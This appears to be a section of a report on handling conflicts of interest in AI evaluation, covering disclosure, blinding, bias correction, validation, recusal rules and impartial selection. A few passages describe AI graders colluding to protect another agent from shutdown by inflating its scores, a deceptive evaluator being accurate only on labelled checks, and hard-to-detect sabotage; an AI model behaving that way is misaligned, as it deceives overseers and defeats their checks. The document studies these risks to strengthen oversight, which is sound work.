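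The argument from trust is also weak because critics can create distrust without good reason. If suspicion alone were enough to exclude an evaluator, a developer or a politician could remove an unwelcome one by attacking them in public. AI evaluation therefore needs the courts' limit, which counts suspicion only if a reasonable observer who knows the facts would share it.

Trust also matters more for some verdicts than for others. When engineers use a grader from their own model's family to find bugs during training, accuracy is nearly all that matters, because no outsider has to believe the result. But if the developer publishes a score to persuade customers or a regulator that the model is safe, a slightly less accurate verdict from an evaluator whom that audience has reason to trust may be more useful.

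## Disclosure, blinding and correction instead of exclusion

An organisation that can't spare a conflicted evaluator can keep them and try to limit the effect of their bias. It can tell readers about the stake, prevent the evaluator from knowing whose work they are judging, adjust the verdicts for a known bias, or check the verdicts against answers it trusts. All of these keep the evaluator's expertise, but they fail in different ways, and disclosure can make the bias worse.

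### Advisers who disclosed a conflict

The case for disclosure is that people who know an adviser has a stake can discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea on 147 students. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for every jar, which an estimator then read.

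In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In two other groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups were told about this conflict, in bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they had no conflict, $20.16 when they had a hidden conflict and $24.16 when estimators knew about the conflict. These averages exclude two suggestions, $0.01 and $4,000, from one adviser in the disclosure group. Advisers also gave private estimates, which earned them money if accurate. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately estimated, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested over $7 more.

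The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they hear, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report some support for both explanations. In one follow-up, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, though a smaller group toned it down. In another, participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

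Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they earned less with disclosure and the advisers earned more. One reason may be that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students for facts such as the US population, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Warning students that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or low answer had no detectable effect on their answers.

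Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse one. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% if they did. Those who knew trusted the advice less but found it more awkward to refuse, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they learned of the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think. A manager who works beside the red-teamer might feel this pressure, but a customer who reads a published report probably wouldn't.

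### How far the experiments apply

Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up better than its effect on the people they advise. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore repeated their experiment in 2011, using house prices. The entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to reproduce that work, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. But Sah, like the original researchers, found little or no evidence that disclosure made people's estimates higher or less accurate.

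Disclosure can also reduce bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norm in their setting, so its effect depends on whether they think that norm is to put clients or themselves first. This is encouraging for professions with strong standards, but AI evaluation is still developing such standards. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers would not get that signal from an evaluator whose bias is unconscious.

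Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion may not apply to AI, because the developer who hires an evaluator is usually not the person who most needs an accurate verdict, and competition for developers' business could reward leniency.

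These experiments mostly involved small payments and advice to one person at a time, whereas a published AI evaluation has many readers, some of them experts who can spot exaggeration. Grader models are also unlikely to exaggerate in response to a disclosure that appears only in the final report. A developer can publish each grader's scores, which is more useful than disclosing the conflict alone because readers can remove the related grader and recalculate.

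Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed conflicted advice properly only if they received unconflicted advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A developer that discloses its staff's stake should therefore publish an outsider's verdict next to theirs, so that readers can compare the two.

### What evaluation reports leave out

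*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for disclosing the context of an AI evaluation. An audit card covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators also have to state their assumptions, justify their choices and acknowledge the limits of their findings.

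The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item. The item on selection, payment and conflicts of interest had the lowest average, 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero on it. All three came from the models' own developers and mostly described contracts with participants in a human comparison group. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes scored zero. METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic was much more open, disclosing that an evaluator had been in talks about a job.

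Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks. Eight required or recommended reporting on these matters, and only two did so for evaluators' access and resources. The researchers acknowledge that longer reports would burden small evaluators and that readers would struggle to verify their contents.

A disclosure form can also take the place of a stricter rule. Bak-Coleman makes this complaint about AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. He says its guidelines help "paint independence over" evaluations that the industry has captured. The criticism is fair where a tie is serious enough to disqualify an evaluator, since disclosing the tie leaves the evaluator in place.

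### Hiding the author

A blinded evaluator still has a stake but can't tell which verdict would serve it. Blinding human evaluators can be simple. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, had two people classify 96 requests without knowing which model was involved, what kind of attack was used, or how earlier people and grader models had labelled the requests.

The two reviewers agreed on all 96 requests. This shows that the criteria were clear, but it doesn't show that blinding removed a bias, because nobody reviewed the same requests unblinded. The researchers had also left out requests that they couldn't interpret using their rules. Blinding also works on a larger scale. According to VentureBeat, the research company Prolific asks a representative sample of people to compare AI models without telling them which model is which. Regular users may still recognise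 a chatbot from its phrasing.

Removing the name from a grader model's instructions is just as easy, but it can increase bias. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when they carried real names. Smaller models did the opposite. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. Because the effect differs between models, a developer would have to test its own grader to learn whether hiding the name helps.

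Graders also respond to familiar text, so a developer can try to disguise an answer by rewriting it. When Chen and colleagues tried this, self-preference fell but did not disappear, probably because a rewrite keeps much of the answer's structure, its examples and any mistakes that the author shares with the grader.

Rewriting has drawbacks too. The rewriter may correct mistakes, which helps the weaker answer. It also leaves traces of its own style, so the rewriter should not be related to the grader or to either candidate. In an audit of conduct, rewriting could destroy evidence, because the grader needs to see the exact commands a model ran and how the model explained them.

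A developer that disguises text should check whether the disguise works, but asking the grader to guess the author is a poor check. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the judges favoured their own students' answers even though they couldn't identify them. A small classifier could. If a classifier can still identify the author of disguised text, the grader may still be responding to the same clues.

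### A trial in which neither side saw the other's material

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem these evaluations were meant to solve. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's usual interface reveals the questions to the developer, which might train later models on them, even by accident. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but developers almost never do this.

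The trial used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory is encrypted so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the software inside, then approve the code that will run. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the recipients the parties agreed on, and shuts down.

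The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used this system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses, and that the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

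AVERI knew it was testing a Google model, and its own staff graded the answers, so the enclave did nothing to stop them from favouring or punishing Google. It therefore didn't provide the kind of blinding that matters for recusal. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents the aim as preventing models from seeing test questions in advance. The method guards against a developer that might game a test, rather than an evaluator with a stake.

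Testing models in an enclave of this kind could still reduce evaluators' dependence on developers. Trask and colleagues note that usually only evaluators with deep relationships with a developer, such as its employees, get access to a model's weights. If an outsider can test the model in an enclave, the developer has less reason to insist on an evaluator it has close ties to. But the developer must still agree to the test, and the enclave doesn't provide the training records and staff interviews that METR used at Anthropic.

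The evaluators also had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it remained proprietary, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof of which software was running. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The authors estimate the extra computing at under 5%, based on earlier measurements, and identify legal agreements and code review as the main burden. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model.

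An enclave could support true blinding if two developers loaded their models under code names and the evaluator received only the answers. The evaluator might still recognize the models by their styles.

### Subtracting the bias

Correction lets a biased evaluator give a verdict, then adjusts it, as Community Notes does with partisan raters. The simplest version estimates how much a grader favours its own model family by comparing its scores with those of other graders or people, then subtracts that amount from the scores it gives that family.

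Subtracting the estimated bias works badly if the bias varies by task. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 7.7 points on common benchmarks but only 3.9 on difficult user requests, so a developer that subtracted 7.7 points from both would overcorrect by 3.8 points on the difficult requests. Scores there would then be too low for the grader's own family by almost as much as they had been too high. A correction helps only if the error in the estimated bias is smaller than the bias itself.

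Zhang and colleagues designed UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) to adjust each comparison separately. It builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings. K controls how far one comparison can move a rating. With K at 32, a model that wins an even match gains 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose a new K and a result between 0 and 1 for each comparison. If it set K to 10 and the result to 0.7, the same win would add 2 points.

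The network bases its choice on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the grader would have written. It learns without human labels, by moving each grader's ratings towards the average rating across all graders.

The researchers trained the network on 500 prompts on which ten models had graded one another, then tested it on 100 new prompts for which people had recorded their preferences. The spread between graders' ratings of the same model fell by 63%, and the average correlation with human judgements rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Before the correction, graders' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other graders' average, and afterwards from 15% below to 4% above. These improvements are large, but correlations across only ten models are imprecise.

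Simply averaging the ten graders' uncorrected ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements. A developer that already has ten graders' verdicts should therefore average them. UDA makes more sense for a developer that can afford to run ten graders once, to train the network, but only one grader in daily use. Training took eight hours on a single graphics card.

The researchers also tried UDA without any information about the grader's own answer. The graders agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human judgements fell to 0.510, well below its level before any correction. So greater agreement between graders is weak evidence that a correction has worked.

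Moving graders' scores towards their average can't remove a bias in the average. Suppose three graders' scores for a model are off by +9, +1 and −1 points, an average of +3. Moving each score halfway towards the average changes the errors to +6, +2 and +1. The sum of the errors, ignoring sign, falls from 11 to 9, but the average is still 3 points too high and the second grader's score is less accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

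The UDA panel could have had this kind of bias. Three of its ten models belonged to the GLM family, made by Zhipu AI, where the lead author was an intern. If those three graders each overrated GLM models by 10 points and the other seven were fair, the average score for GLM models would be 3 points too high, and UDA would pull the fair graders towards that average. The high correlation with human judgements suggests that any such bias was modest, but a panel with one grader per family would have been safer.

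### Checking a grader against human labels

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer who advises companies on testing AI products, accepts that models can be biased towards their own outputs. But in *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (hamel.dev, 2025), he argues that a grader's agreement with human judgements usually matters more than its model family. He recommends asking the grader narrow yes-or-no questions and testing it on human-labelled examples that weren't used to adjust it. If it does badly, he suggests considering another model. He doesn't recommend switching by default, because adding a new supplier can take considerable work.

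Husain looks at two rates. For a grader that flags unsafe answers, the true positive rate is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and the true negative rate is the share of safe answers it passes. Together, they also allow a correction:

true share of unsafe answers = (share flagged + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

A company that compares models should calculate the grader's true and false positive rates separately for each model family. Suppose 10% of answers from two models are unsafe, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers from both. It catches 90% of the rival's unsafe answers but only 70% of those from its own family. It would flag 13.5% of the rival's answers and 11.5% of the related model's. Correcting both figures with the average true positive rate of 80% gives 11.3% and 8.7%, so the related model still looks safer. Using the separate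 rates gives the right answer, 10% for both.

The main objection to relying on validation is that labelled examples are scarcest for the behaviour that most needs oversight. If a model commits sabotage in one session out of 1,000, experts would have to label about 20,000 sessions to find 20 cases. Even if the grader caught all 20, its true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Experts may also mistake clever sabotage for harmless behaviour, and a grader that made the same mistake would score perfectly. Planting known cases reduces the labelling needed, but it tests the grader only on the kinds of sabotage that someone thought to plant.

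This objection limits Husain's advice more than it refutes it. A company can find out whether a related grader is good enough by labeling a few hundred customer-service replies, but it can't do the same for a catastrophic failure that nobody has yet seen.

### Compared with exclusion

| Measure | Need for ground truth | Main cost | Resistance to an evaluator that wants to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
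| Disclosure | None to make it, but readers need some to know how much to discount | Time spent on reporting | Low, because the evaluator can omit a tie or exaggerate more |
| Blinding | None | Little for removing names, more for rewriting | Moderate, until the evaluator works out who the author is |
| Correction | Human scores, or other graders that don't share the bias | Extra grading for each kind of task | Low if the evaluator can tell when someone is measuring it |
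| Validation | A large set of reliable labels | Experts' time | Low for the same reason |
| Exclusion | None to apply the rule | Lost expertise and a replacement | High, if the replacement is honest |

Correction and validation need the most ground truth, and a developer with enough of it hardly needs the evaluator. They are useful when a developer has trusted answers for a small set of cases and wants to apply what they show about the evaluator to many others. This works only if the evaluator behaves the same way on both. An evaluator with an unintentional bias probably will if the cases are similar, but a deceptive evaluator can be accurate on the labelled sample and lenient on the cases where it has a stake. In the peer-preservation experiments, models inflated another agent's scores when a low score would have led to that agent's shutdown, and a validation set without that threat would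 not have revealed the inflation.

The case for excluding an evaluator depends on how easily the developer can replace it. Switching to another grader model may take less work than an elaborate correction. Blinding or a published second opinion is worth more effort when the evaluator is one of the few specialists in a dangerous field.

Of these measures, only exclusion removes the conflicted evaluator's verdict, so it protects best against deliberate deception. But it still depends on someone discovering the stake, so an evaluator can avoid exclusion as easily as disclosure by hiding the tie from the person assigning the work.

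## Running a recusal rule in an evaluation pipeline

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each enter a model in a comparison and each supply a grader model. A recusal rule stops every grader from scoring its own developer's model. A different pair of graders then scores each model, and if some graders score more leniently than others, the rule can produce a false ranking.

### How exclusion distorts a ranking

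In this example, all three models deserve 6 out of 10, and no grader favours its own side. Grader A adds a point to every score, grader B adds nothing, and grader C subtracts a point.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A (adds 1) | no score | 7 | 7 |
| Grader B (adds 0) | 6 | no score | 6 |
| Grader C (subtracts 1) | 5 | 5 | no score |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Model C ranks first because the harshest grader did not score it, and model A ranks last because the most generous grader did not score it. If every grader had also scored its own model, all three averages would have been 6. Asking more questions would not remove the gap, since it would appear on each of them.

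Exclusion can reverse a ranking that all the graders agree on. If model A deserved 6.3, all three graders would score it above model B, but its average after exclusion would be 5.8, below model B's 6.0. Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, identified this problem in rankings of people, universities and countries.

The distortion between two equally good models equals the difference in their graders' leniency, divided by one less than the number of graders. In the example, that is 2 ÷ 2, or one point. With 12 graders and the same two extremes, it would be 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the harshest and most generous of 12 graders were 219 points apart on essays marked out of 1,000. With a gap that large, exclusion could separate two equally good models by about 110 points on a panel of three that included both graders, and by about 20 points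 on the full panel.

A large panel gives considerable protection against differences in grader severity. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer 420 questions and score one another's answers, leaving self-ratings out of the ranking. Adjusting for each grader's severity moved no model by more than one place.

### Correcting for leniency

The simplest correction treats each score as a sum:

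score = candidate's quality + grader's leniency + random error

In this example, graders A and B gave model C scores of 7 and 6, so A is one point more generous than B. Graders B and C gave model A scores of 6 and 5, so B is one point more generous than C. If average leniency is zero, the leniency of A, B and C must be +1, 0 and −1. Subtracting each grader's leniency from the scores it gave turns every score into a 6.

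Graders A and C also both scored model B, and their scores differed by two points, as the other comparisons imply. Six scores allow only this one check on the equation, so a real comparison should use more graders.

The equation assumes that a grader is equally generous to every model it scores. If grader A likes model B's style because B learned from A's outputs, the equation will count part of the extra credit as B's quality. It also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, although a generous grader can't add a point to a 10. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second assumption by using a model from educational testing. That model predicts the chance of each mark from the candidate's ability, the task's difficulty and the grader's severity, and lets the steps between marks differ in size.

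Graders must also overlap in the models they score. If only developers A and B take part, A's grader might give B's model a 7 while B's grader gives A's model a 6. Those scores don't show whether B's model is better or A's grader is more generous. A neutral grader that scored both models would settle the question, but the developers' graders would then add nothing to the comparison.

Katoch and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a public set of GPT-4's verdicts and estimated that GPT-4 favoured its own company's models by 0.411 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn an even match into a 60% chance of winning. But with GPT-4 as the grader, favouritism is hard to distinguish from real strength in OpenAI's models. The researchers' full correction also raised the estimated ability of OpenAI's models, whereas removing favouritism should lower it.

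No correction can solve the problem completely. Ng and Sun proved that a ranking method that discards self-awarded marks can't satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. Roughly, the conditions are that a better mark never hurts a candidate, that names don't matter, and that the ranking respects a unanimous preference.

Comparing answers in pairs avoids part of the difficulty, because a grader's general leniency applies to both answers and cancels out. Awuni and colleagues re-estimated the strength of their four model families after removing every comparison in which a grader judged its own family, and the estimates stayed the same to four decimal places. This exact match is surprising because same-family bias differed between the families, but it suggests that excluding such comparisons does little harm in a balanced set of pairs.

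A developer should still collect the scores that its recusal rule excludes. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) test for favouritism by adding a term for each combination of grader and candidate to a statistical model, then checking whether the expanded model predicts the scores better. Nobody can estimate the term for a grader and a candidate from its own family without scores for that combination. Margalit and colleagues collected self-ratings to check for favouritism but did not count them, and found that most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did.

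### Marking down rivals

A grader can help its own model without scoring it, by lowering its competitors' scores. Suppose the three models are again equal and all the graders are equally generous, so every model averages 6. If grader A takes a point off models B and C each, their averages fall to 5.5 and model A wins. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, a model's ratings of its competitors can still affect its rank.

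The additive correction defeats this crude version by treating a point taken off every score as harshness and adding it back. A selective attack works better. If grader A takes a point off model B alone, the correction treats only part of the deduction as harshness, so model B still finishes a third of a point behind model A. Model C, which manipulated no scores, finishes a third of a point ahead of A.

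Grader models in ordinary use probably don't lower rivals' scores as a strategy. But a developer that trains a grader or writes its scoring guide could produce the same result, perhaps by penalising a habit common in a rival's answers. The US health department's contract rule prevents this by keeping a conflicted reviewer out of the whole competition. That is the best solution if enough capable evaluators have no entry of their own.

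### Impartial selection

When the only capable judges are also the candidates, the organiser can change how their votes count. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call a rule impartial if nothing a participant says can affect whether that participant wins. Ordinary voting fails this test because a vote can change a rival's total even if it leaves the voter's own unchanged. Many scientific conferences have the same weakness because they accept the submissions that reviewers score highest. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that reviewers whose own work would be rejected can gain by marking down work that would be accepted.

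*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proposes dividing the participants at random. Suppose a government wants to shortlist two of six models, and the only good graders belong to the six developers. It randomly puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. Graders score only the models in the other group, and the top model in each group is shortlisted. A's grader can influence which of D, E and F is shortlisted, but not whether A is, so it has nothing to gain from a dishonest score.

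The drawback is that the best two models may not both win. If the government splits six models at random into two groups of three, the best two land in the same group 40% of the time, so one of them loses. Alon and colleagues give an example with six participants in which the chosen pair has four votes and the best possible pair has five. In the worst case, their two-group method selects winners with an average of a quarter of the best possible number of votes. With more places to fill, a version with more groups comes close to the best possible total. For a single winner, Fischer and Klimm found a randomised rule in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that guarantees half the maximum, the most any impartial rule can guarantee.

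For AI models, the organiser should put all models from the same family in one group. The method ignores scores within a group, so it would also exclude every verdict a model gives on another member of its family.

These guarantees require randomness. Suppose A and B vote for each other, and a fixed rule selects A. Under an impartial rule, B can't gain by withdrawing its vote, so A must still win even though B now has the only vote. Alon and colleagues proved that a similar failure can occur with any number of participants and places, unless everyone wins.

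Their proof lets participants abstain, but Holzman and Moulin proved a different limit for the case in which everyone must nominate someone else. No impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a candidate nominated by everyone else wins. The organiser also can't just count anonymous ballots, because the effect of a vote has to depend on who cast it. The best rules Holzman and Moulin found divide participants into districts and look for a majority winner in each. If no district has one, the prize goes to a default winner named in advance, who may have no nominations.

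These results are less discouraging for safety decisions than for prizes. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) avoids the limits by sometimes allowing more than one winner, and a survey by Olckers and Walsh concludes that flexibility in the number of prizes is crucial. A safety test can pass every model that meets a fixed standard, in which case failing a rival doesn't help a developer's own model pass.

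The theory of impartial selection assumes that participants care only about whether they themselves win. But a developer may gain customers when a regulator blocks a competitor, so it would still have a reason to score competitors harshly. Developers in different groups could also agree to give each other high scores. Alon and colleagues showed that a rule that withstands such pacts can guarantee little more than picking winners at random. Impartial selection is therefore a fallback for contests without outside graders.

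### Judges who decide for themselves

Someone also has to decide which evaluators have a conflict. Federal judges in the United States usually decide this about themselves. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, between 2010 and 2018, 131 judges had taken part in 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. Section 455 requires a judge to withdraw over a single share, so most of these cases needed only a check, with no difficult judgement.

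The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases* reports that about two-thirds of federal district judges had disclosed shares in individual companies, and about a fifth of those judges had heard at least one case involving a company they held shares in. Roughly two-thirds of the rulings in those cases favoured the judge's financial interest. This doesn't prove bias, because large companies may win just as often before judges who own no shares in them.

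In reply, Chief Justice Roberts accepted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* that the judges had broken the rule, but noted that district courts had received 2.5 million civil cases in those years, which implied 99.97% compliance. He added that much of the judges' work in the 685 cases was routine, and that the newspaper had not reported any case in which the shares affected a judge's decision.

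The 99.97% figure overstates how reliably judges withdraw when they should, because most of the 2.5 million cases gave the judge no reason to withdraw. If judges held shares in a party in 1% of the cases, they failed to withdraw in about 2.7% of those. If they held shares in only 0.1%, the failure rate was about 27%. Nobody has published how often judges held shares in a party, so the actual failure rate is unknown.

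Roberts also pointed out that 83 of the 131 judges had only one or two lapses. Those judges can account for at most 166 cases, which leaves at least 519 for the other 48, an average of more than ten each. He conceded that the problem for those 48 was inadequate ethics training.

Many of the judges' explanations suggest carelessness. Van Orsdol reports in *Reining in Recusals* that at least five had forgotten to update their lists of holdings, and two blamed software that recognised a company only if its name matched exactly. Two didn't know that a spouse's retirement account counted. Another thought it was enough to tell the parties and withdraw if they asked, although the statute doesn't let parties waive a financial interest.

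After the newspaper contacted the judges, 56 of them notified the parties in the affected cases, according to The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest*. A House subcommittee held a hearing within weeks, as ABA Journal's *To recuse or not* reported, and Roberts promised more training and better software. Congress then passed a law putting judges' financial disclosures in a searchable online database. Van Orsdol objects that the law still leaves other people to spot the conflicts and does nothing to ensure that the disclosures are complete.

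Better software may not be enough. The courts adopted conflict-checking software after a similar newspaper investigation in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*.

Van Orsdol writes that litigants hesitate to ask a judge to recuse, because a judge who refuses will go on to decide their case and may resent the request. A junior red-teamer who doubts a manager's impartiality would have the same worry. AI evaluators should therefore disclose their ties, and someone else should check the disclosures and decide whether to recuse them.

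### Removing a strict evaluator on purpose

A rule that makes exclusion easy encourages misuse. Van Orsdol argues that all three branches of the US government now use recusal for strategic advantage. Motives can be hard to determine. In 2022, for example, Donald Trump's lawyers asked a judge appointed by Bill Clinton to withdraw from Trump's lawsuit against Hillary Clinton. The appointment was a real link to the defendant's family, but a successful request would also have given Trump another chance at a judge he preferred.

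In AI evaluation, removing one assessor can change the result. Suppose five assessors rate a model's risk at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the developer may release it only if the average is below 5. The average is exactly 5, so the developer can't release the model. If the developer has the strictest assessor removed, the average falls to 4.5. A replacement who rated the risk at 5 would bring the average only to 4.6, which would still allow the release.

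A developer that wants to challenge an evaluator should have to do so before anyone scores the model, but this gives limited protection, because it can already tell from past reports who is strict. The more important requirement is that the challenge identify a tie that the rule covers, not just an opinion or a harsh earlier verdict.

A developer can also create a tie by offering a critic a consulting contract or making a small donation to the organisation where the critic works. If any payment from the developer requires recusal, a $100 donation could remove the evaluator it most wants to avoid. Requiring recusal only above a minimum amount makes this more expensive, and letting recipients avoid recusal by returning unwanted money within a few weeks makes it harder.

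If a critic accepts a large contract from the developer, the critic has a conflict of interest, whatever the developer intended, and should withdraw. The rule should then prevent the developer from benefiting from the withdrawal. It could take away the developer's right to challenge the replacement, and bar developers from hiring or funding their assessors during an evaluation and for a year afterwards. An evaluator who turns down an offer, or whom the developer has attacked in public, should stay.

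### One release taken through the rule

Suppose a developer called Alder wants to release a model, Alder 5. An independent clearinghouse appoints an official with no ties to Alder to apply the recusal rule. A second official decides any challenge to the first.

Twelve weeks before the planned release, the official opens a register of ties. Human evaluators list their jobs, job offers, shares, fees, grants and major funders, and the financial interests of close family. The register also lists each grader model's developer, its base model and any other models whose outputs helped train it. Alder separately lists everyone it has paid, funded or tried to hire. The official compares the two lists, including the names of subsidiaries, so a tie goes unnoticed only if both sides leave it out.

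The rule covers jobs and consulting from the past three years, the same period NIH uses for joint research. It has no time limit for people who worked on Alder 5 or its safeguards, since they would be judging their own decisions.

| Evaluator | Tie to Alder | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 4, a grader model | Same developer | Scores go on record but don't count |
| A rival's grader model | Its maker says it trained on Alder's outputs | Scores go on record but don't count |
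| Staff red team | Salaries and shares | May report failures but not certify safety |
| First biologist | Consulted for Alder 18 months ago | May brief the panel but not vote |
| Second biologist | Turned down a job at Alder last month | Stays |
| Outside laboratory | Free access to Alder's models | Stays, and its report discloses the access |

Alder challenges the second biologist, who has called Alder's earlier models reckless. The official rejects the challenge because a critical opinion isn't a tie. Alder may appeal once, and the second official must answer within ten days, so neither side can use the procedure to stall.

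The official then replaces the two excluded graders with models from unrelated companies. A new grader may be harsher or more generous than the old one, which matters because Alder 5 has to average below 3.0 on a scale of misconduct. Each replacement therefore scores 60 old transcripts that human experts have already scored. One replacement is 0.4 points harsher than the experts. It later gives Alder 5 an average of 3.2, and subtracting the 0.4 points corrects this to 2.8.

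That looks like a pass, but 60 transcripts may be too few. If the differences between the grader and the experts have a standard deviation of one point, the corrected score could plausibly lie between 2.55 and 3.05. With 240 transcripts, the range would narrow to between 2.67 and 2.93, entirely below the limit. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 essays marked by people were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove, but a result this close to the limit needs more. The official should also settle the correction before the grader sees Alder 5. Otherwise, someone could choose the transcripts that gave the most convenient answer.

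The grader must not change in the meantime. In the essay study, all five switches to a newer version of a model changed its severity, once by 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. The official keeps each grader on the same version and repeats part of the check on the last day of testing.

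With the verdict, the clearinghouse publishes a record of who was excluded, the general nature of each tie, who decided on the exclusion, and whether Alder had asked for it. The record also includes the excluded evaluators' scores. Suppose Alder 4's scores agreed with the experts' on the old transcripts, which all came from other companies' models, but it gave Alder 5 only 2.2. The 0.6 gap between that and the replacement's corrected score could have several causes, but similar gaps across many releases would be good evidence of same-family bias. The panel shouldn't see the excluded scores until it has reached its verdict.

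### When nobody is free of conflict

One part of the test checks whether Alder 5 could help someone make a chemical weapon. Only three available specialists can judge this. One consulted for Alder last year, another advises its main competitor, and the third owns shares in both companies.

A court would apply the rule of necessity here, but a developer's need is usually weaker than a litigant's because the developer can postpone a release. The official should therefore first search more widely for another evaluator, including abroad, and consider whether a few weeks' training would qualify someone else. If Alder caused the shortage by hiring the other specialists, it should accept the delay.

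Waiting can also be dangerous, for example if Alder 5 would replace a model with a serious security flaw. The official may then use conflicted specialists, but must state in writing why nobody else could do the work. The third specialist can sell the shares. The other two have opposing ties, so the official can appoint both. Each should record a separate estimate before they talk, and where possible they should work on questions whose answers a laboratory or computer program can check.

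If their estimates still fall on opposite sides of the limit, the official should apply a default set by the rule rather than average them. For a safety test, that default should be no release. Any approval that relies on conflicted specialists should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless someone without a tie has confirmed it.
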